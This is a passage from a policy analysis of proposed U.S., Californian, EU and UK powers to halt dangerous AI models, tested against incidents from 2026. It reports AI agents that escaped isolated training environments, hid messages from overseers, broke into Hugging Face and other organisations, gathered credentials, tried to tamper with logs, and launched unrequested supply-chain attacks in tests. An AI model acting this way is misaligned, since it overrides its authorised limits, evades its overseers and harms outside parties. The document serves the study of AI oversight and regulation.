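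Whether a person directed the AI system should affect what kind of order the government issues more than whether it issues one. If a customer is directing the attack, suspending that customer's account may be enough. If the model is acting without direction, suspending one account may achieve little, because the model could do the same thing while working for another customer.

Officials will often have to act before they have seen the developer's records. The law could let them issue a brief order based on a provisional match, then require them to lift it as soon as the developer's logs showed that the match was wrong. This would give the developer a strong reason to produce its logs quickly, which a subpoena may not do.

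### Proposals for better evidence

The simplest proposal is to make companies keep logs. The EU's AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A provider must also tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect later investigation of a serious incident. The draft Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives is weaker, because a company has to preserve its telemetry and model weights only after receiving an order. There was no order in the Hugging Face case. Instead, state attorneys general demanded on 3 August, three weeks after the attack, that OpenAI keep its records and warned of sanctions if it did not, according to Forkast.

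Keeping records for six months would be enough for most attacks but too short for the contaminated water. Keeping everything for longer would be expensive and would require storing many private conversations. A company could reduce both problems by keeping a full record of its agents' actions and deleting ordinary chats sooner. It should also store copies where its agents cannot reach them, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. These measures would not help if a criminal ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

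Another idea is to give every agent an identifier, a code it would present to other computer systems to show which company was responsible for it. If a delivery firm's agent accidentally overloaded a hospital's website, the hospital would know whom to call. Identifiers would help less with an agent trying to avoid detection, because it could use somebody else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI had also given many of its agents one shared login for an internal service. Separate logins would be an easy first step, although stolen ones would still mislead investigators.

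The most ambitious proposal is independent investigation. METR wants outside researchers to establish which models were involved in an incident, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people or colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

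The review by Wijk and colleagues was useful, but OpenAI set its terms. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised the restrictions and suggested compulsory investigations for incidents above a set severity, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates American plane crashes but cannot ground aircraft, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The AI Incident Reporting Act would protect developers' reports in a similar way. Reports by investigators of AI incidents would need the same protection, because companies often arrange their own investigations through lawyers, and American courts sometimes let them withhold that work. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist them.

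An investigation board would have less crash data than the NTSB and would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Its final reports would nearly always arrive too late for an emergency order. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, and even that would have been of little use in July 2026. The board would mainly help in the next emergency, when officials would have a better idea of which records to ask for first.

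Legislators would also have to decide which incidents the board must investigate. A death or damage threshold would be a poor choice, because the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and investigators may not know the cost of an incident until they have finished. A better trigger would be a developer's model gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's systems.

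## Acting on imminent risk: proof, decision-makers and review

An official who acts before any harm has happened has to show what an AI system is likely to do next, which is harder to document than the cause of a past harm. Three American texts would allow action on such a forecast: the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act and California's November report. They differ most in whom the official has to convince and whether that happens before or after the order takes effect.

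### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers any company that has trained or started to train such a model, regardless of revenue, so a laboratory that sold nothing could receive an order about a model it used only in-house.

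The order can be narrow. Suppose a developer learns that its new model gives unusually good advice on making nerve agents, and that several customers have begun asking for that advice. The Secretary could suspend the model, forbid its use for chemistry, cut off those customers, or allow the model to run only while a particular safeguard is working.

The July draft in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed kinds of harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now or will soon, even if the harm is years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more strictly, because the bill uses "catastrophic risk" alone for its planning duties and adds "imminent" for emergency orders, so the extra word should make a difference. The drafters could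 settle this by requiring that the harm be likely to start before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

In an urgent case, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The Secretary learns of the danger. The largest developers must keep an independent verifier, a licensed outside organisation that assesses their safety measures. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.
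2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer that chance promptly afterwards.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it.
4. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
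5. The Secretary makes a written finding, with facts and reasons, and issues a final order. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. If a company requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A company that asks on the first day gets its decision by day 31. If the provisional order expires before a final order is issued, the Secretary can issue another provisional order only if the facts have materially changed.

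Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. If the company could fix the problem, the order must state how. In the nerve agent example, the developer's engineers would learn from the order which answers the model had to stop giving. The Secretary must withdraw the order, or part of it, once the company has met the conditions or the danger has passed. A company that thinks this has happened can apply for withdrawal and must get an answer within 14 days.

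The standard of proof is fairly low. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules also use it for suspending a contractor suspected of fraud, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is less than the "more likely than not" standard in an ordinary lawsuit. The lower standard seems about right for a short order, but less so for one that the Secretary has renewed three times.

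The bill also calls for a technical assessment before the final finding, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. A Secretary who never published methods would never have to prepare an assessment. A deadline for publishing them would close this gap.

The hearing's obvious weakness is that the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the Secretary was right. The company sees all the information behind the order, but it cannot ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary instead lets the provisional order expire after 45 days, a court may never consider whether there was enough evidence for it.

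After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judge must set a timetable within 10 days, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and cannot reject a reasonable decision just because they would have decided differently. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could lead to 10 years in prison.

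Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The public would see only final orders, with redactions. A hospital that lost access to a model under a provisional order might have to wait weeks for an official explanation.

### A judge before the order or after it

Under the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic drafted, a judge would make the initial decision on whether to suspend a model. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the main developers and their models. Business Today reports that developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could then ask a judge of the same Washington court to suspend the model.

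The 72 hours for reporting would start when the assessment was complete, according to *Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. An evaluator that saw an alarming result on the second day of a three-week assessment could apparently wait until day 24 to report it. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which is better, though a verifier could still delay its conclusion.

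An evaluator might hesitate because the developer is its customer. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that examined OpenAI's agents, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. California's report suggests officials could assign evaluators to companies instead. This would remove part of the pressure, because an evaluator would no longer depend on the developer for its next contract.

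Requiring a judge's approval need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. The larger uncertainty is what Commerce would have to prove. The press reports describe a foreseeable and imminent danger but give no standard of evidence. If the judge had to find catastrophe more likely than not, the government could not act on a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill thousands of people.

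Under the proposal in California's report, a judge would review the order after it is issued, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. The report grew out of an executive order that Governor Newsom issued in the autumn. He asked a group of experts to recommend changes to state law and to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models before they caused more harm, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

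UA.News reports that state officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

The developer would be responsible first for containing the problem, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not. This is sensible because a company can usually stop its own model faster than an official can draft an order. But officials in Sacramento would need to know when the company had failed, which could mean deciding whether to believe engineers who asked for six more hours.

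The report also recommends that developers prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly. If a plan had worked within 20 minutes in tests, but in an incident the model was still running after two hours, officials would have good reason to conclude that containment had failed.

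"Compelling evidence" is a demanding standard for an emergency. It is reasonable for facts about the present, such as whether a model has ignored a shutdown command, but much less reasonable for predictions such as how many people will die next week, which nobody can know. The legislature could require strong evidence of what the model has done and accept weaker evidence about the consequences.

### Europe and Britain

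Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model, for example after its scientific panel has warned of a specific risk. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce it. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

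The Commission's procedure suits a risk that develops over months. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of imposing its own measures. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The provider can challenge a measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

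Britain does not appear to have an equivalent power over AI models. In an extreme case, ministers might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or "is about to occur". An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as loss of life or disruption to energy supplies, so ministers do not have to wait for the damage. They must also show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days.

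No British government has ever used this power, and it is much broader than an AI law would need to be, but its time limits are a useful model. An elected body would have to vote on a British emergency measure within about a week, while no American text gives Congress or a state legislature a vote on a particular order.

| Power | What officials must find | Proof | Who decides | Speed | Duration |
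|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view | "Adequate evidence" if there is a hearing | Commerce Secretary | Immediate | Up to 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same risk, in a written finding | "Adequate evidence" if there is a hearing | Commerce Secretary | After the hearing, or after 10 days if the company doesn't request one | 90 days, renewable |
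| AEGIS Act | Foreseeable and imminent risk of severe harm from one of three causes | Not public | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Depends on the evaluator and the court | Not public |
| California's report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control, which the developer has not contained | Compelling evidence | State officials | Immediate | Until the danger passes |
| EU AI Act | For risk reduction, serious concern about a systemic risk | Commission's evaluation | European Commission | Usually at least 10 working days | No fixed limit |
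| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An actual or approaching emergency | Ministers' judgement | Ministers | Immediate | 30 days, if Parliament approves |

### The cost of waiting

A few days can matter a lot. Suppose a faulty agent is emptying online accounts, and the total damage is $1 million on day 0 and doubles every day. The damage would pass $100 million on day 7 and $1 billion on day 10.

A government that could act only after $1 billion in damage would therefore start three days later than one with a $100 million threshold. Both would act much later than a government that could act on a forecast, which could stop the agent after $8 million in damage if officials recognised the pattern on day 3. When harm grows this fast, allowing action on a forecast prevents more damage than lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $100 million.

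The reporting deadline also makes a large difference in this example. Each 72-hour delay multiplies the damage by eight. If the developer discovered the problem on day 0 and reported it after 48 hours, as California's report recommends, the damage would have reached $4 million. After the 15 days that SB 53 allows for incidents without an imminent threat, it would be almost $33 billion.

Real damage would not double every day for long, because the agent would run out of easy targets and banks would start blocking it. Harm can also grow more slowly. If the damage doubled every week, it would take nearly seven weeks to reach $100 million, and a 72-hour delay would increase it by only about a third. Officials could then give the company a fair hearing before issuing an order. The FRONTIER Act allows for both fast and slow harm, since the Secretary may skip advance notice only if the danger leaves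 no time for it.

### Weighing an order against its cost

The earlier comparison between a shutdown's cost and the harm it prevents assumed that the order would work completely. A rule that allows for partial success is to act if

**probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the loss the order would avert > cost of the order**

Suppose a model might cause a $1 billion loss, and a shutdown costing $50 million would avert 80 per cent of it. If the loss were otherwise certain, the shutdown would prevent $800 million in losses. The shutdown therefore breaks even when the probability of the loss without it is $50 million divided by $800 million, or 6.25 per cent.

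The table applies the same rule to two other measures, with equally invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $50 million | 80% | 6.25% |
| Disabling one capability | $10 million | 60% | About 1.7% |
| Full shutdown after thieves have copied the weights | $50 million | 20% | 25% |

At a probability of 10 per cent, the shutdown has an expected benefit of $80 million and costs $50 million, a net gain of $30 million. Disabling one capability has an expected benefit of $60 million and costs $10 million, a net gain of $50 million. The full shutdown is better only when the probability is above 20 per cent. Officials who compared the shutdown only with doing nothing would use it far too often. This is a good practical argument for the "least restrictive measure" in California's report.

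The rule's main weakness is that it depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models but also 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 in 100 models is dangerous, a flagged model has about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to make a shutdown worthwhile. If only 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is under 2 per cent, which is too low. There have been too few AI emergencies to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

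Officials can also adjust an unreliable probability to suit the decision they prefer. An official who wants to act can raise an estimate from 5 to 8 per cent, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. Asking two independent groups for estimates before showing them the cost of the order would make this harder. Keeping a record of past estimates would also help, although the record would take years to build up.

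The damage the order would do is uncertain for a different reason, because it depends on who relies on the model and whether they have a substitute. Switching off a chatbot might inconvenience 10 million people, while switching off a model that helps ambulance dispatchers could kill someone within an hour. A developer can estimate its lost revenue fairly easily but may not know that a dispatcher's software uses its model. A register of the hospitals, power companies and emergency services that depend on each major model would help officials more than a better formula.

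The rule does not account for who bears these costs. It also treats all losses as recoverable, which is a poor assumption for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. In those cases, it makes sense to act at a lower probability than the calculation gives. The rule also cannot override a harm threshold set in law.

### The export controls of June 2026

The export controls on foreigners' use of Anthropic's models are the closest American example of action on an imminent risk. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the halt, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

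The episode shows that the government can already act quickly on a worrying discovery, in this case a report that researchers could get past one model's safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act's purpose-built procedure, Commerce would also have had to describe the danger, say how Anthropic could fix it and set conditions for lifting the order. If there was time, Anthropic could have explained beforehand that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and that alone might have led to a narrower restriction. The main export control law also exempts decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, so even the FRONTIER Act's delayed review would have been an improvement for the company.

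But the FRONTIER Act might not have replaced the export controls. A way around a model's safeguards does not by itself create a material risk to more than 50 people, and Commerce could not issue an emergency order without establishing that risk. It could still have justified the export controls on the separate ground that foreigners should not have access to such advanced technology.

Under the Act, section 8 is the only way for federal officials to restrict a model when they act substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but not otherwise. An administration with weak evidence of catastrophe might therefore find it easier to use another law and avoid section 8's safeguards. The AEGIS Act's ban on suspensions by other agencies seems broader, although its effect on Commerce's export controls is uncertain.

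A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also stay in force, without a court examining the evidence, for more than twice as long as the June suspension. A law written for AI incidents is better than an improvised remedy only if safeguards such as court review apply early enough to be useful.

### Political misuse and fair hearings

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes political misuse of an emergency power a realistic concern. Raul writes that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration then tried to stop every federal agency and contractor from doing business with the company.

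Requiring a written finding and a list of conditions makes misuse harder, because officials would have to invent a specific danger and defend it to Congress. But the FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a cabinet secretary, who must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The Under Secretary is also a political appointee.

Courts could hear some constitutional claims before a final order, because the bill preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. A company would more likely argue that the section is valid but that the Secretary used it to punish the company's opinions. The wording does not clearly cover that argument, so the company might have to wait until the 45 days were nearly over. A judge might hear the case anyway, because the Supreme Court usually requires very clear language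 before it reads a law as barring courts from hearing constitutional claims. It would be simpler for Congress to let a judge review any provisional order within a few days.

The Constitution does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it put the public in danger. The Court emphasised that the owner could get a prompt response afterwards, because the government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for a hearing decision, which is hard to justify for a service that could lose many of its customers in a week. The Act also does not give those customers a hearing.

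The AEGIS Act deals with political misuse better than the other proposals, because an independent judge has to agree before the government can act. But a hesitant official or an unpersuaded judge could prevent a necessary shutdown. One compromise would be to let the Secretary impose a restriction for 72 hours and require a judge's approval to extend it. In the account-emptying example, a government that stopped the agent on day 3 would have until day 6 to convince a judge, and the damage would remain at $8 million.

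### Powers that exclude other agencies

Both federal proposals try to make one procedure exclusive. The main argument for exclusivity is that a company should not have to satisfy the Pentagon, Commerce and Homeland Security at once, or win its case against one agency and then face a second order from another.

The danger is that nobody can act if Commerce does nothing, because the FRONTIER Act's limit expressly includes the president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and a Secretary of Commerce who shared that view might never use the power. Commerce also promotes American business, so it has a reason to hesitate even under another president.

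An exclusive power could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as drafted in July, no law other than the FRONTIER Act would authorise action against a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8, which the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to an incident that had already occurred, not to a future risk. But in a real emergency, the incident would usually be the best evidence of the risk, so the developer would have an obvious basis for a lawsuit. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to either bill.

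States would keep more freedom than the word "exclusive" suggests, because the clause binds only federal officials. Another part of the FRONTIER Act stops states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but it does not mention emergency shutdowns. California could therefore probably issue its own orders, although developers might challenge the requirement for independent tests of their containment plans.

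### Copies that an order cannot reach

California's report accepts that it would be difficult to disable models already running on independent servers, according to Al Bayan.

An order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified versions of the model and, unless it states otherwise, new models trained largely on the original's outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order by making a small change to the model and releasing it under another name. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it.

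An order to the developer does not clearly reach a cloud company that runs a published model for an unrelated customer, because the cloud company is not helping the developer. The Secretary could not send the cloud company a separate order unless it has trained a frontier model itself. The Act could allow orders against large hosting companies, which would cover many of the remaining copies, but not those on private computers.

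A shutdown order could quickly stop the copies of leading commercial models that most people use, because those copies run on the developer's own service or a large cloud provider. But the value of an order falls sharply once the weights have spread, as the break-even table shows. An order is therefore most valuable before a model is released or stolen, when there may be no victims yet. This seems the strongest practical reason for letting governments act on a risk instead of waiting for deaths or damage.

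### Proposals in Congress since November

Emergency powers have attracted more interest since the November elections, but little new legal text has appeared. Rep. Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and the use of AI to build new AI models. None would alter section 8, so the gap in court review may well remain.

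On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further in one respect by asking Congress to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will enter Congress in January, has promised to introduce an AI safety bill.

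Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks, possibly the same one.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest by declaring AI a national emergency, though Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can do that. Even a president's declaration would only activate emergency powers that Congress has already written into other laws. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A general pause would not need a trigger, since it would apply whether or not any particular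 model had done something dangerous.

California may act first, since its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Both new Democratic majorities in Congress are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any federal emergency power will probably need President Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

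## Testing the triggers on the incidents of 2026

SB 53 was the only main American text in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so nobody has yet applied the federal bills or California's proposed emergency power to a real event. Five incidents from 2026 give some idea of what these proposals would do. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the losses.

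### The five incidents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that happened while the company was training several research models in May and June, none of which it intended to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise that the agents' message board existed or what it meant. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the system's limits had become more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced them.

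The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. On 9 July an agent looking for answers took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

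On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations were misconfigured, which suggests they lacked a barrier, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through one.

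The fourth case was entirely simulated. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

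In the last case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The obvious harm is to privacy, which the American thresholds for deaths and damage do not cover.

### The results

The table assumes that the two federal reporting duties cover the models involved. For emergency orders, it also makes the generous assumption that officials knew the facts while the conduct was happening. "Yes" or "no" means that answer is clearly stronger, and "arguable" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

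| Trigger | OpenAI training runs | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic breaches | UK simulation | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: covered incident | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| SB 53: report | No | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: report | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
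| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | No | Arguable | No | No | No |
| AEGIS Act: suspension | No | Arguable | No | No | No |
| California's proposal: emergency order | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | No |

### The Kill Switch Act

None of the five incidents would meet the Act's harm limb. Even if the Hugging Face attack had cost $10 million to investigate and repair, that would be a tenth of the $100 million threshold. Whether any of the incidents triggers the Act therefore depends on the limbs that require no harm and on the exclusion for testing.

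The government would have a good case over the attack if conduct were the only test. OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which comes close to admitting that they pursued an unintended goal. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group. At least one recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised.

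The main obstacle is the testing exclusion, which Anadolu Agency and Tom's Hardware both thought would probably keep the attack outside the emergency power. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not OpenAI's controlled environment, but OpenAI could rely on the undefined words "other structured testing". The same argument would arise over Anthropic's breaches, though the government's position might be slightly better there because a misconfigured evaluation was arguably never controlled.

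The bill also may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally. DHS would need the broader reading of the bill, under which a large company's unreleased models count. The bill more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sold access to it, but that model played a smaller part.

The exclusion mentions testing but not training, so the agents' behaviour during the training runs in May might be a covered incident even if the much more serious attack in July was not. OpenAI could object that this kind of training consists largely of setting tasks and grading the answers, which resembles structured testing. It could also object that a half-trained internal model is out of scope. I doubt the drafters intended either outcome, and a single sentence on training would settle the matter.

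The UK simulation clearly would not qualify, because it was a test and had no effects outside the test. The Medicare case would depend on what the agent was doing at the time. If OpenAI was testing the agent, the exclusion might apply. If the agent was working for a customer who had not asked for those files, officials could argue that a government health portal is a "high-stakes context" and that the agent had ignored its instructions.

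### The reporting duties

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The likely reason is that SB 53 requires a loss of control to cause injury before it must be reported. It should not have mattered that the main model was unreleased. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature clearly expected some reports about internal models.

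SB 53's deception provision comes closer to applying, since the agents tried to tamper with logs. But the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and deception by agents trying to get the answers to a test is weak evidence of that. The other four incidents fall short of the triggers for similar reasons.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover all five incidents. Its exclusion for testing would not exempt OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not secret cooperation or attacks on outsiders. OpenAI had also seen similar behaviour in training, so the evaluation was not the sole cause. The UK simulation would qualify because the U.S. House of Representatives draft separately covers capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software, and that category has no exclusion for tests.

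Whether each incident qualifies under the FRONTIER Act depends on the phrase "loss of control", which the Act does not define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, which was not written by a lawyer, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. It is hard to think of an ordinary meaning that would exclude the Hugging Face attack, in which agents operated for days on another company's servers without their developer's knowledge. The training runs are less clear, because OpenAI could still have stopped them. Anthropic could argue that its models attacked the targets they could reach and that the people who configured the evaluation made the mistake. In the Medicare case, one agent opened some files, which may be too small a lapse to count as a loss of control.

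These differences could have mattered before the attack. If the internal team's observations in late May had triggered the reporting deadline, the AI Incident Reporting Act would have required a report by 7 June at the latest, 32 days before an agent first took over somebody else's application on Modal. On the broad reading of "loss of control", the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have passed by 3 June. OpenAI might have argued that one team's observations did not count as the company's knowledge, but a legal duty would at least have given the team a reason to tell somebody senior.

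It is much less certain that a report would have prevented anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company resumed its cyber evaluations two days after the security incident of 5 July. An official reading a short report about agents leaving each other notes might have been no more alarmed than OpenAI was.

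### Orders based on a forecast

Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act gives Commerce an emergency power that covers internal use and has no exclusion for testing. Commerce could therefore have ordered OpenAI to stop the July evaluation, but only if it could show a foreseeable and material risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

I think Commerce would more likely have lost than won. In its favour, the agents had extensive control of Hugging Face's systems by 12 July, and an intruder with that access could have destroyed or corrupted many companies' data. The Act also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a cause, and "adequate evidence" is a fairly low standard. But the agents' messages were about finding test answers, and none of the published ones suggests a plan to destroy anything. The AEGIS Act uses the same figures and also covers cyberattacks,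 so the answer is the same. Its process starts with a periodic assessment, which would probably have been too slow for an attack lasting a few days.

California's proposal is easier to satisfy because a serious risk of losing human control is enough. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI had failed to contain the problem. OpenAI did not contain the agents from 9 to 19 July because it did not know what they were doing. The proposal refers to a company that cannot or will not act, and a company arguably cannot act on a problem it is unaware of. OpenAI had noticed something during the training runs, but the danger was smaller then. Anthropic could presumably have fixed its evaluations without an order.

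The UK simulation would have been a stronger basis for an order if OpenAI had planned to release Astra without its filters. A model that attacks out-of-bounds targets in more than a quarter of runs is a worrying product, even if it has hurt nobody. In that case, the Secretary could have allowed the release only if OpenAI kept the filters in place.

### Figures, exclusions and scope

Harm requirements explain most of the "no" answers, including all five under SB 53 and nearly all of those under the FRONTIER and AEGIS orders. Lowering the thresholds would change little, because for incidents like these it matters more whether a trigger requires harm at all than whether it requires 10 deaths or 50. If the FRONTIER Act used the Kill Switch Act's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million, Commerce would have a better case over the Hugging Face attack but still no case over the training runs or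 the Medicare files. SB 53's threshold for loss of control is a single injury, and the Hugging Face attack did not meet even that.

Most of the doubt under the Kill Switch Act comes from its testing exclusion, which covers the setting where most of the known break-ins occurred. Meta's models also hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The break-ins probably cluster there because testers tell models to attack things, often with the safeguards in customers' versions turned off, so an escape is most likely to hurt an outsider during these tests. If Congress stopped the exclusion from covering effects outside the test environment, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches would both move close to "yes", at least for the commercial models.

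Scope matters for fewer cells, but it would matter for the worst of the five incidents. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover its research model, which did most of the damage. Removing the exclusion alone might therefore allow an order about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the research model.

Despite these gaps, eleven more members of the U.S. House of Representatives cosponsored the bill between 15 September and 19 October, after the summer's incidents became public. They may expect a committee to fix the wording, or they may think a flawed power is better than none.

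### Whether the triggers should have fired

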